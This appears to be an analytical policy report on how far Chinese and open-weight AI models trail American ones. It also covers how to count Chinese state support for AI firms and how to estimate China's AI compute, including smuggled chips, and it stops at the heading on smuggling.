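Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates how far open models lag behind closed ones, using data from the nonprofit evaluator METR on the length of tasks that models can finish. A task's length is the time it would take a skilled person. Mozilla found that the best closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open ones could. The length that closed models can manage had been doubling every 5.5 months, so the lag is 5.5 × log₂(1.74), or about 4.4 months.

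Mozilla also found that open models were improving faster, with a doubling time of 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. But if their true doubling time were 4.5 months, catching up would take about twenty months, so these trends are an unreliable basis for a forecast.

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 soon after Zhipu released it on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model's overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, about six months before GLM-5.2. Its hacking ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, about four months before GLM-5.2. Zhipu had described the model's coding ability as between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, both newer than Opus 4.6, but CAISI found it significantly worse than Opus 4.6 on the unpublished PortBench.

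The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 together in July, and only on hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests. In one, ExploitBench, a model receives a version of the Chrome browser's code-running software that has a known flaw, and tries to build an attack from it. Kimi K3 earned 32 percent of the available credit and GLM-5.2 earned 24 percent. Kimi K3 did not achieve the worst outcome, running any code the attacker likes on the victim's machine, with any of the 41 flaws. The strongest models achieved it with an average of 20.

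The other test used a simulated company network of about 20 machines and a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one attempt out of ten. The network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result shows that Kimi K3 can sometimes complete an attack on a small, badly protected network once someone has given it a way in. It is little evidence of whether the model could do the same to a well-defended network, such as a bank's.

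The institutes did not convert these scores into months. Their overall rating of Kimi K3's hacking ability is based only on ExploitBench, so it has a wider margin of error than the ratings of other models.

| Who measured it | Models compared | Subject | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models | General | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and best closed models since January 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
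| Mozilla | Best open-weight and best closed models | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 and US models | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and US models | General | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 and US models | Hacking | About 4 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro and closed models | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 and closed models | Hacking | 6–7 months |

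These figures describe models that already exist. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in late November that the gap could grow to as much as nine months as Washington tightened export controls and cracked down on distillation. That forecast is about compute and access to American models, so tests of today's models cannot show whether it is correct.

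### Why the figures differ

Estimates of how far a rival's models lag differ, and probably the largest single cause is whether the developer could have seen the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. A developer can train on tasks that resemble a public benchmark, or accidentally on the benchmark itself, since copies of the questions circulate online. Either way, the score rises more than the model's general ability. American companies can do this too, so the larger gap on private tests suggests only that open-weight developers benefit from it more.

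The estimated gap also depends on the mix of subjects tested. In two separate reports, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 on eight of the same benchmarks. The two models scored within about two points of each other on seven, and GLM-5.2 was seven points ahead on the eighth, a hacking test. Yet CAISI matched DeepSeek V4 Pro to an American model from August 2025 and GLM-5.2 to one from December. Between the two reports, it dropped the abstract puzzles, on which DeepSeek had done poorly, and added ExploitBench. Some of the apparent narrowing of the gap from eight months to six may therefore come from the change of tests. A committee tracking the gap from year to year should ask the agencies to rerun old models on the new tests.

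Keeping the same tests forever does not work either, because once the best models score close to 100 percent, a weaker one seems to catch up only because the leader has no room to improve. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up?* avoids this by using a different set of benchmarks for each period. By its measure, open models took until December 2024 to match GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released that May.

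Estimates of the gap also differ in which models they compare. Comparing open models with closed ones is different from comparing Chinese models with American ones, because Amazon's Ergo is open and a Chinese company can keep a model closed. In testimony to a House committee, Mahmood (2026) cited an Epoch AI finding that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. Epoch AI's four-month figure is for open-weight models of any nationality since January 2026. The two figures cover different groups and periods, so the difference between them does not show that China nearly halved the gap.

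Finally, testers treat safeguards differently. CAISI switched off the American models' outer safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, to measure the most the models could do. According to Mozilla, Artificial Analysis scored Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as customers receive them, with fallbacks for some requests. That may lower the American scores and make the gap look smaller. CAISI's approach is better for judging what American laboratories can build, but the customer version is the right one to test when judging what a criminal can use.

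Analysts could reasonably write that China's best released models likely trail America's by three to eight months in general ability. They could have high confidence that the gap exists but only moderate confidence in its size. They should also name the tests behind the figure, since readers cannot otherwise compare it with next year's.

### What US officials have concluded

The agencies' public judgment is much vaguer. Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director of National Intelligence, told the Senate in March 2026 that the intelligence community considers China "the most capable competitor" in AI (Gabbard, 2026, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*). She was presenting the 2026 Annual Threat Assessment. Her statement ranks China first among America's rivals, but it would be equally true if China were one month behind or three years behind. She gave no probability or confidence level.

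The written assessment has more on how China uses AI. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) quotes a passage describing China as "driving AI adoption at scale" at home and abroad, using its talent, data, government funding and foreign partnerships. This passage is about how many people and organisations use Chinese AI rather than how good the models are.

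Congressional committees have made bolder claims. In 2025 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party argued that the American lead was probably about three months, not the often-cited 18, according to HSToday's *U.S. House Select Committee Report*. The timing may have influenced that view, since *How far behind are open models?* found that the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 model.

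On 20 November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee published a joint report on Chinese models. In the foreword, the chairmen wrote that the public can no longer assume Chinese models are "safely six months behind" in critical areas of national security, particularly cybersecurity. Their main evidence is GLM-5.3, which Zhipu released in August. In September an American AI developer reported that GLM-5.3 could build complete cyberattacks on its own at a level comparable to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged in April to be too dangerous for general release.

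If that is right, the gap in building such attacks was about four months. Barry's estimate of six to seven months for the same model would put it at the level of January or February, before Mythos Preview. The two findings may be compatible, because Barry used an index of general hacking ability and the American developer was describing one part of it. In its notes on *GLM-5.3*, Zhipu reports the largest gains in that part, with scores more than double those of GLM-5.2. CAISI had given GLM-5.2 a score of 21 on ExploitBench and Mythos Preview 57, so GLM-5.3 would have to score about 2.7 times as high as GLM-5.2, not just twice as high, to draw level.

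Zhipu's own tests, for which it chose the comparison models, also produced flattering results for GLM-5.3. On ExploitBench, only two of the models compared, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored higher, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

The chairmen's use of the word "safely" is better supported than the number. They point out that anyone can strip the safeguards from a downloaded model for a few thousand dollars' worth of compute. Anthropic can cut off a customer who uses Claude to attack a hospital, but Zhipu cannot take back a model that someone has downloaded. A free model that is six months behind may therefore help a criminal more than a better one that refuses the request, even if Barry's figure is exactly right.

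The report also shows how quickly a measurement can go out of date. Zhipu released GLM-5.3 two months after GLM-5.2, using the same base model and changing only the later stages of training. An NIE that took six months to write and relied on CAISI's July test would have described a model that Zhipu had already replaced.

### What the tests miss

**Unreleased models.** *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* (The Cipher Brief, 2026) cites Carlos Perez of the security firm TrustedSec as saying that China runs models it has not made public, so the real gap could be smaller or larger than it looks. The same problem exists on the American side. Suppose an American company finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and a Chinese company finishes its equal in September and releases it in October. The gap is six months by release date and eight by completion date. The tests measure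 only the gap by release date. US intelligence agencies could in principle learn the Chinese completion date, but the American one is "blue team" information (information about their own side), which they do not normally collect.

CAISI can partly fill this gap because American companies give it access to some models that the public cannot use. Its report on GLM-5.2 includes scores for Mythos Preview, which solved 80 percent of PortBench, while GLM-5.2 solved 42 percent. Chinese companies are unlikely to offer the same access.

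China could also stop releasing the weights of its best models. The House Homeland Security Committee notes that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. American testers would then have to rely on a paid service, if China offered one, and on stolen copies or second-hand accounts. Measuring capability, the most reliable part of an AI estimate, would become more like assessing a foreign missile.

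**Test setups can favour one model.** Small choices can move scores by more than their stated margins of error. CAISI used a special prompt from Zhipu for GLM-5.2's mathematics tests, and without it the scores were 5 to 10 percent lower. GLM-5.2 scored 21 on ExploitBench in CAISI's own report and 24 in the joint report with the British institute two weeks later. Agent software designed for one company's models can also raise their scores. A tight limit on text penalises a model that reasons at length, even if it costs little to run. DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of the seven benchmarks where CAISI compared their costs. A buyer with a fixed budget could therefore run it for longer, but a test that gives every model the same amount of text doesn't account for that.

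**Military systems.** A model that writes good software may be of little use for steering a drone whose radio link the enemy has jammed. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, told The Cipher Brief that military systems have to cope with poor data, deception and lost communications. Public benchmarks test almost none of this. CAISI also couldn't download a Chinese targeting system to test it, so analysts would have to judge one from exercises, purchase records and intercepted messages, much as they judge other weapons.

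The Cipher Brief also argues that a lead of a few months matters little to armed forces that take years to adopt new technology. Estes agrees that speed of adoption matters more once models are good enough, and warns that a three-month lead can vanish if the other side puts its models to work faster. The same may be true of the civilian economy. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the congressional commission on US-China economic and security relations, contrasts American labs' heavy spending on the most advanced models with China's emphasis on open development and rapid deployment. If the commission is right, China could trail on every benchmark in this section and still get more out of AI in its factories. To judge that, analysts would need company surveys, procurement notices and figures for how much work the models do, all of which are far harder to get than test scores.

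## Counting state support for AI companies

State support is any benefit a government gives a company on better terms than the market would. This excludes shares that a state fund buys at the market price. Most published totals include such purchases in full, so these totals probably overstate state support.

### The channels and their records

China supports AI companies in at least seven ways, and each leaves a different trail.

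| Channel | What is public | What is usually missing |
|---|---|---|
| Central and local grants | Official notices; accounts of listed companies | Grants to companies that publish no accounts |
| Government investment funds | Fund registrations and some deals | The price and conditions of each deal |
| State shareholders | China's company register; listing prospectuses | Stakes held through companies abroad |
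| Cheap loans | National lending totals | The interest rate each company pays |
| Subsidised compute and electricity | Announcements of local schemes | How much each company used, and at what price |
| Tax relief | The tax rules; accounts of listed companies | Tax bills of unlisted companies |
| Purchasing | Tender notices; revenue breakdowns in prospectuses | Purchases by the security services |

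Zhipu and MiniMax listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, so analysts know far more about their finances than about those of DeepSeek or Moonshot.

Provinces and cities run many of the schemes. FPRI's *From Vouchers to Visas* (2025) describes local governments offering model subsidies, incentives to attract skilled staff, and compute vouchers, which pay part of a company's bill for rented chips. Electricity discounts can be worth as much as a large grant. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts all year uses 876 million kilowatt-hours, so a discount of 0.2 yuan per kilowatt-hour would save it about 175 million yuan a year. But a low tariff isn't always a subsidy. A data centre beside a dam in western China may pay little because the power has few other buyers.

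Lending totals are even harder to interpret. Small and medium-sized technology companies owed 3.27 trillion yuan at the end of 2024, 21.2 percent more than a year earlier, according to China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance*. That total includes companies outside AI, and a loan is support only to the extent that it is cheaper than a commercial one. If interest rates on these loans averaged one percentage point below commercial rates, the benefit would be about 33 billion yuan a year.

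Tax relief mostly helps companies that are already profitable. China taxes the profits of approved high-technology companies at 15 percent instead of the usual 25. The lower rate is valuable to Tencent but worth little for now to Zhipu and MiniMax, which lost more than $10 for every $1 they earned, according to China Innovation Watch (2026).

State purchasing may matter more to Zhipu. In the first half of 2025 it earned 85 percent of its revenue by installing models on customers' own computers, and its customers included state-owned enterprises. These sales had a margin of 59 percent, which is not unusual for software but could also mean that state customers overpaid. To find a subsidy, analysts would have to compare the prices state and private customers paid for the same product.

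### The headline sum and the benefit over market terms

Suppose a state fund invests 1 billion yuan in an AI company and accepts an expected return of 3 percent a year, where private investors would want 12 percent. Counted by the headline sum, the support is 1 billion yuan. Counted by the benefit over market terms, it is

1 billion × (12% − 3%) = 90 million yuan a year.

The difference is so large because the fund owns shares that it may be able to sell, whereas a ministry that makes a grant gets nothing back. If the fund holds the shares for ten years and the yearly benefits are discounted at 12 percent, the subsidy is worth about 510 million yuan today, still only about half the headline sum.

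The headline sum measures how much cash the company could spend on chips and engineers, and the benefit over market terms measures how much it gained by dealing with the state. Trade lawyers use the second approach. Under the World Trade Organization's subsidy agreement, a government's share purchase confers a benefit only if it departs from the usual practice of private investors.

The 12 percent is the weak point of this estimate because nobody can look it up. The subsidy would be 50 million yuan a year if private investors would have accepted 8 percent, and 170 million if they would have required 20 percent. If no private investor would have funded the company on any terms, there is no market rate to compare with, and an analyst could reasonably treat most of the billion as a gift.

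The best evidence of whether a state investment includes a subsidy is usually the terms that private investors accepted in the same funding round. WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026), which traced the owners of five leading Chinese AI companies through corporate filings, gives an example. A national AI fund invested in DeepSeek in June 2026. On the reported terms, it received the only outside shares with votes, while the commercial investors took non-voting units that they could not sell for five years. If everyone paid the same price, the state got a better deal than the private investors, so the subsidy was zero or less.

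Conditions attached to the money also reduce its value. Wang explains in *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* that local officials often require a company to bring investment back to their area. If a Beijing company has to open an office it doesn't need in Chengdu to get Chengdu's money, the cost of the office should be subtracted from the subsidy. More than 80 percent of Chinese venture and private-equity deals also include a redemption clause, which forces the company to buy back the investor's shares with interest if it misses a target, such as listing on a stock exchange by a set date. Money on these terms is closer to a loan than to an investment, and in about two-thirds of cases the founder is personally liable.

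### How totals go wrong

Many of the largest figures describe money that governments have promised rather than spent. Wang reports that Chinese government guidance funds, the state's main vehicles for investing in favoured industries, have amassed 7.7 trillion yuan ($1.1 trillion). That is the registered capital of 2,178 funds across all industries at the end of 2024, and the funds had not necessarily received it. Excluding funds that build infrastructure with private partners, the total is 6.44 trillion yuan, against a target of 10.39 trillion. Quoting the target would therefore overstate the promised money by about 60 percent.

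A similar confusion has reached Congress. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April about China's "new $138 billion national venture capital guidance fund". Wang puts the national fund at 100 billion yuan, or about $14 billion, and says it is meant to mobilise a trillion yuan of regional and private capital over its lifetime. The $138 billion appears to be that trillion yuan converted to dollars, so treating it as central government spending would overstate that spending by a factor of ten.

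Double counting is a bigger problem with investment funds than with government budgets, because the funds invest in each other. The 100-billion-yuan national fund has three regional funds beneath it, registered at about 30 to 47 billion yuan each, and these invest in smaller funds that private managers usually run. Adding the national fund to the regional ones would give 190 to 241 billion yuan, but much of that is probably the same money counted twice. The third phase of the "Big Fund" for semiconductors supplied part of the capital for the 60-billion-yuan National AI Industry Investment Fund, set up in January 2025, so adding those two together would also count some money twice.

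Funds and companies also have an incentive to call ordinary projects "AI". Once Beijing names a priority, local governments rewrite their funds' mandates to match it. A city already planning a warehouse with automated shelves can then describe it as an AI project, and the money spent on the shelves counts toward the national total for AI support.

State money can also replace private money. If a city fund puts 1 billion yuan into a company in place of private investors who would have invested the same amount, the company has no more to spend. The private investors may then put their billion into another AI company or into government bonds.

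In China, state money has partly replaced private investment that the state helped to drive away. Chen (2026) reports in *How Beijing became China’s biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* that state-affiliated investors supplied more than 90 percent of the capital committed in China's private-equity market in 2025, up from just under 79 percent in 2021. The share would rise from 79 to 90 percent without any increase in state investment if private investment fell by 58 percent. Private investors did retreat in those years, because of American restrictions and Beijing's 2021 campaign against large technology companies. By 2024 venture fundraising was at its lowest in almost a decade.

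### What the published estimates measure

The most careful study of government investment in Chinese AI is *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI*, by Beraja, Peng and colleagues (2024). They started with 1,863 government venture capital funds, which had total capital of $912 billion by mid-2023. The funds had placed 73 percent of their investments in other funds instead of companies, so the researchers traced the money through up to four layers of ownership and linked more than 90 percent of it to businesses that make or sell something. They found that $184 billion went to 9,623 AI companies between 2000 and 2023.

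Tracing the money to its final recipient avoids most double counting, and it counts investments that funds actually made. The method is weaker at identifying AI companies. The researchers searched the business descriptions in China's company register for keywords, which included "machine learning" and "neural networks" but also "automation", "robotics" and "big data". This produced about 1.4 million AI companies, far more than the term would normally cover. Government funds placed 23 percent of their money in companies with these keywords, and private funds placed 21 percent. Because the same loose definition applies to both, this comparison is more reliable than the $184 billion figure.

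The $184 billion figure is also too old to show how much state support today's AI developers have received. The data end in 2023, the year DeepSeek and Moonshot were founded, so almost none of the money can have gone to them.

Summaries have made the result even less clear. Fewer than 1 percent of the 1.4 million companies with the keywords received government venture money, but Stanford SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China* describes 23 percent of the investment as going to 1.4 million AI-related firms.

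In August 2026, WireScreen examined the ownership of model developers and found that state bodies owned 0.28 percent of DeepSeek, 4.9 percent of Zhipu and 18.1 percent of Moonshot's Chinese operating company. Moonshot's share register listed no government bodies, but WireScreen found eighteen by looking up who owned the funds and partnerships on the register, and then who owned those owners.

These percentages measure ownership, not subsidies. The largest state holder in Moonshot, with 7.4 percent, is the national pension fund, which may simply want a good return. The figures also leave out any shares in a holding company abroad, where foreign investors usually put their money, so the state's share of the whole Moonshot group could be quite different from 18.1 percent.

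The city of Chengdu invested 300 million yuan in Zhipu in early 2025, in one of three state-backed rounds within weeks, according to The Manila Times (2025). Caixin Global's *China’s Zhipu AI Secures $140 Million Investment From Shanghai State Funds* (2025) reports about 1 billion yuan from Shanghai and 500 million from Zhuhai Huafa, a state-owned investment company. The reported investments total roughly 1.8 billion yuan. If the nine-point gap in the worked example applied to all of it, the subsidy would be about 160 million yuan a year, but the reports don't give the terms of the investments.

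| Source | Method | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beraja and colleagues | Traced government fund investments to companies with AI keywords | 2000–2023 | $184 billion to 9,623 companies |
| Wang | Cited the registered capital of guidance funds in all industries | To end of 2024 | 7.7 trillion yuan committed |
| Chen | Cited the state-affiliated share of committed private-equity capital in all industries | 2025 | More than 90 percent |
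| WireScreen | Traced the ultimate owners of AI companies | August 2026 | State holdings of 0.28 percent (DeepSeek), 4.9 percent (Zhipu) and 18.1 percent (Moonshot) |

None of these figures measures the benefit over market terms.

In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee published a joint report on Chinese models. Its Annex B, "State Support for Chinese AI Developers", is at most two pages long, which is enough to list investors and schemes but hardly enough to work out what each company would have paid on the market. In the foreword, the chairmen write that leading developers sustain heavy losses with support from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised compute. Adding up these three kinds of support could count some of it twice, because an investment fund that buys shares is also a shareholder.

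The chairmen add that American developers struggle to match Chinese prices. Subsidies are one possible reason, but there are others. Wang says that competition among more than a hundred Chinese models cut the price of using them by over 90 percent. *China's Techno-Industrial Strategy in the Xi Era* (DiPippo, Sine and Lenain, 2026), a RAND study of Chinese industry in general, found that weak inflation has lowered China's real exchange rate since 2021, adding to the advantages Chinese companies get from industrial policy and scale. A count of subsidies would not include this exchange-rate effect.

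### Comparing China with the United States

A fair comparison of Chinese and American state support has to count both in the same way, and published comparisons often don't. Beraja and colleagues note that China's government venture funds invested about as much each year as the United States spent on all new industrial policies. But the Chinese funds received shares for their money, while much American industrial policy consists of grants and tax credits that the government never gets back. If support were counted only as the benefit companies received beyond market terms, the Chinese figure would fall far more than the American one.

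The same problem affects semiconductors. Wang compares the 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion) in the third phase of China's Big Fund with the $52.7 billion that Congress appropriated in the CHIPS and Science Act. Under the worked example's assumptions, ten years of cheap capital from the Big Fund would be worth about $24 billion today, less than half the American sum. Wang warns that the fund is one part of a larger system of subsidies and tax preferences, so this calculation doesn't show that the United States supports its chip industry more.

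Two comparisons come closer to measuring both countries the same way. Wang compares the 7.7 trillion yuan in China's guidance funds with the Small Business Investment Company programme, in which the US government backs private investment funds, and finds the Chinese total about twenty times as large. Both figures are headline totals for public-private investment, and neither is specific to AI. Beraja and colleagues compare research spending. They cite an estimate that China's government invested up to $10 billion in AI research and development in 2018, and put American investment in AI-related research projects at about $6 billion over the first two years of the Biden administration. China therefore probably spent more, but the years differ and the Chinese figure is an upper limit.

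The US government also took a 10 percent stake in the chipmaker Intel in 2025, as the research centre CSET noted. That is a larger share than Chinese government bodies hold in Zhipu. A full count of American support would also include state tax exemptions for data centres and the value of military contracts.

### Paying, directing and causing

People arguing about Chinese AI often conflate three claims that can each be true without the others: that the state pays a company, that it directs the company, and that its payments caused the company's progress.

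Payment is the easiest form of state support to prove. Company registers, prospectuses and fund accounts show who invested, and intercepted contracts could show the terms. Analysts could conclude with high confidence that Chinese state bodies have invested in DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu.

To show that the state directs a company, analysts need evidence that officials can change what the company does, or have already done so. Voting rights, board seats and contractual vetoes show that officials have the power, and a company that follows an instruction against its own commercial interest shows that they have used it. The size of the state's stake is a poor guide to either. The state's largest known stake among these companies is in Moonshot, but it is held indirectly, several layers below the registered shareholders, and the founder holds 51.8 percent. Its smallest known stake is in DeepSeek,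 where it has a vote, but the founder owns 81.6 percent and WireScreen describes the June deal as leaving voting control with him.

The state can also direct a company without paying it. In 2021 Chinese regulators fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan for anticompetitive behaviour, which probably influenced its managers more than any grant could have. China also regulates algorithms more actively than the United States does, as American Affairs points out.

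Companies often do what the government wants for their own reasons. The House Homeland Security Committee calls the release of open-weight models a deliberate Chinese strategy, backed by state policy and capital. But a developer whose models trail America's also has a commercial reason to give them away, because free models attract users who would not pay for weaker ones. An order issued before a company decided to release its models would be good evidence of state direction, but a speech praising open models after the release would be very weak evidence.

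Causation is the hardest of the three to establish, because analysts have to estimate how the company would have done without the money. Beraja and colleagues found that AI companies with government venture money increased their software output by about 500 percent by the end of 2023, a faster rate than companies with private venture money. The faster growth doesn't by itself show that the money worked, because the government-backed companies started from a much lower level. Private funds had picked companies that had produced three times more software at the time of investment, and those companies stayed ahead in total output. A company that goes from 2 products to 12 grows by 500 percent, while one that goes from 6 to 30 grows by only 400 percent despite adding more than twice as many products.

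Beraja and colleagues adjusted for each company's age and earlier output when they compared levels and growth, but they could not adjust for everything a fund manager knew when choosing companies, such as the quality of the founders. Government money may therefore have gone to companies that were already good, rather than improving them. The researchers say more evidence is needed on whether the innovation justifies the investment.

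They also found that, among companies that received both government and private investment, 71 percent received the government's first. Private funds were much more likely to follow when a government fund had chosen the company itself than when the government's money came through another fund. This suggests that private investors were responding more to the government's choice than to its cash. If so, a small state investment could steer a great deal of private money, and a subsidy total would miss most of its effect. But the private funds may also have been following the government funds' good judgment, or investing in companies they would have found anyway.

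A better test would compare companies that narrowly won state funding with ones that narrowly missed it, since the two groups should otherwise be similar. Outsiders rarely see the rejected applications, but intelligence agencies might be able to obtain a fund's internal rankings, which would be more useful for this question than another list of grants.

### The case for private capital and talent

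*Full Stack*, a RAND paper on Chinese AI policy (Chan, Smith et al., 2025), concludes that innovation at private technology companies drives most of the growth in Chinese AI. It argues that state support has made the industry more competitive, particularly through research, talent and subsidised compute, but that some of it is wasteful, including the way chips are allocated to companies. Wang reports that many data centres built since 2023 have stood idle or run at 20 to 30 percent of capacity, and that developers have scrapped more than 100 projects. Subsidies for idle data centres count towards total state support even though they don't help anyone train a model.

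The sums also favour the private explanation. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu made 208 billion yuan of capital investments in the first half of 2026, according to Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing*. The whole National AI Industry Investment Fund has 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion). *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026) reported that DeepSeek was raising at least $12 billion in October with Tencent's backing, which is also more than the fund has. Rhodium's forecast that 13 companies will invest 932 billion yuan in AI in 2026 is less useful here because it includes three state-owned telephone companies.

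The timing of state support also matters. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, funded the laboratory through his hedge fund. The national fund bought its stake in June 2026, after DeepSeek had released R1 in January 2025 and V4 Pro in April 2026, so that investment cannot have contributed to either model. DeepSeek might have received earlier help through tax relief or cheap electricity, but crediting the state with R1 would require evidence of that help.

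Chinese AI companies also depend on skilled researchers. Chan told the House committee that Chinese researchers made up as much as half of those at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022, and that their published work contains real innovations. WireScreen examined 52 leading figures in Chinese AI and found that 16 had worked at Microsoft, most of them at its research laboratory in Beijing. An American company therefore trained many of the people now competing with American companies. The Chinese state also helps develop talent by funding universities such as Tsinghua, where Zhipu began, but professors' salaries are not normally counted as subsidies to the companies their students later start.

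Private money explains less of Zhipu's growth. The company has large losses, and it has several city governments among its investors and state-owned enterprises among its customers. Tencent, Ant and Meituan also invested, so Zhipu might have survived without the state, though perhaps with fewer staff and less compute. An analyst could reasonably judge with low confidence that state support likely helped Zhipu grow, and with moderate confidence that it was very unlikely to be the main cause of DeepSeek's progress up to early 2026.

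The state's largest effect may come through chips, where Rhodium Group expects state investment to stay concentrated. Chinese chips made up 41 percent of the country's AI chip market in 2025, according to figures Chan cited, whereas Nvidia alone held at least 90 percent before 2023. The Big Fund helped build SMIC, the country's leading chip manufacturer. A laboratory that buys Chinese chips at the market price records an ordinary purchase and no subsidy, even if the chips would not exist without state money.

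## Estimating how much compute has been diverted

Neither Beijing nor Washington publishes a count of the AI chips that Chinese companies use. Outside researchers have tried to make one, as in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, and an intelligence estimate would face the same task. It would have to add four terms:

total compute = domestic chips + lawful imports + smuggled chips + chips rented abroad.

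All four are in H100-equivalents, based here on 8-bit operations per second. The China AI Power Report Act calls for diverted chips as a percentage of China's compute, which is harder to estimate accurately than the number of smuggled chips because an error in any term changes the percentage.

The figures in this table are invented, to show how the errors combine.

| Term | Range (million H100-equivalents) | Smuggled share if only this term varies |
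|---|---|---|
| Domestic chips | 0.5–1.0 | 19–24% |
| Lawful imports | 0.3–0.5 | 20–22% |
| Smuggled chips | 0.2–0.8 | 10–30% |
| Chips rented abroad | 0.4–1.0 | 19–24% |

With every term at its midpoint, the total is 2.35 million and smuggled chips make up 21 percent of it. The lowest possible share combines the fewest smuggled chips with the most of everything else:

0.2 / (0.2 + 1.0 + 0.5 + 1.0) ≈ 7%.

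The highest share combines the most smuggled chips with the fewest of everything else:

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.4) = 40%.

Both extremes are unlikely, because all four terms would have to be at the edge of their ranges at once. If each term is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range, and the errors are unrelated, the share will be between about 11 and 31 percent nine times out of ten. But the errors may be related. A company that can't get smuggled chips will probably rent more, and that makes the extremes more likely.

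The estimated share depends most on the smuggled term, which moves the share by 20 points. Doubling the domestic term moves it by only about five. A committee that wants a better percentage should ask first for more collection on smuggling. If it wants to know the total, which runs from 1.4 to 3.3 million, rented chips matter just as much as smuggled ones.

### Domestic chips

Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, and SMIC manufactures many of them. Analysts can estimate a factory's output by multiplying the number of silicon wafers it processes by the number of chips that fit on each wafer and by the yield, the fraction of chips that work. They can infer the number of wafers from the factory's size and the machines it buys, but the yield is a trade secret. In its April 2026 report *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must*, the House Select Committee on the CCP cites yields of 5 to 20 percent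 for Huawei's Ascend chips and 60 to 80 percent for Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A factory that processed 50,000 wafers a year, with 60 chips on each, would make 150,000 working chips at a 5 percent yield and 600,000 at 20 percent.

A memory shortage can limit chip output even when yields are good. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which manufacturers stack next to the processor. The committee cites an estimate that China will make only enough of it in 2026 for 275,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. An analyst who counted only processors could overstate output several times over, unless Huawei has a large stockpile of foreign memory.

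Some of the "domestic" chips also contain foreign parts. According to the committee, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made nearly three million processor parts for the Chinese company Sophgo, which ordered them as its own and passed them to Huawei. Analysts who count the finished chips as Chinese output will overstate how many China can make once the Taiwanese parts run out. If they count the chips as diverted instead, they have to remove them from the domestic term to avoid counting them twice.

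US officials estimated that Huawei could make at most about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* tests an assumption of 800,000, double the highest public estimate, and finds that Huawei would still have produced only about 5 percent as much computing power as Nvidia. A large error in estimating domestic production could therefore leave the conclusion that Huawei is far behind intact, but it would distort any estimate of the share of China's compute that was smuggled.

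Measuring compute in H100-equivalents also makes Chinese chips look more useful than they are. In *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI describes the chips' software as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable, and expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, found that only two of 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025 had been trained on Chinese chips (*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, 2025).

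### Lawful imports

Lawful imports should be the easiest term to count, since sellers keep records, customs officers log shipments and the Commerce Department receives licence applications. But some imports needed no licence. Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with the export controls, and China imported almost $18 billion worth before Washington restricted the chip in April 2025. Those chips were equivalent to only about 220,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The conversion undervalues the H20, whose fast memory makes it better at running models than its processing power suggests.

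A photograph of an older Nvidia A100 in a Chinese data centre isn't evidence of smuggling, because the owner may have bought the chip lawfully before Washington first imposed controls on advanced AI chips in October 2022.

The most common mistake is probably counting orders or permissions as deliveries. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency, issued *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which replaced its policy of normally refusing licences to sell Nvidia's H200 to China with case-by-case review. An H200 has more memory than an H100 but the same processing power, so each counts as one H100-equivalent.

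The Select Committee cites reports that Beijing had approved purchases by Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and that more than 400,000 H200s could reach China's leading AI companies. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, reports that Nvidia had made about 250,000 by early March, when it stopped to wait for import approvals from Beijing. China had still not received any by April, according to Feith's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs* (2026). An analyst who took either of the first two figures as the number of these chips in China that month would have overestimated it.

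### Smuggled chips

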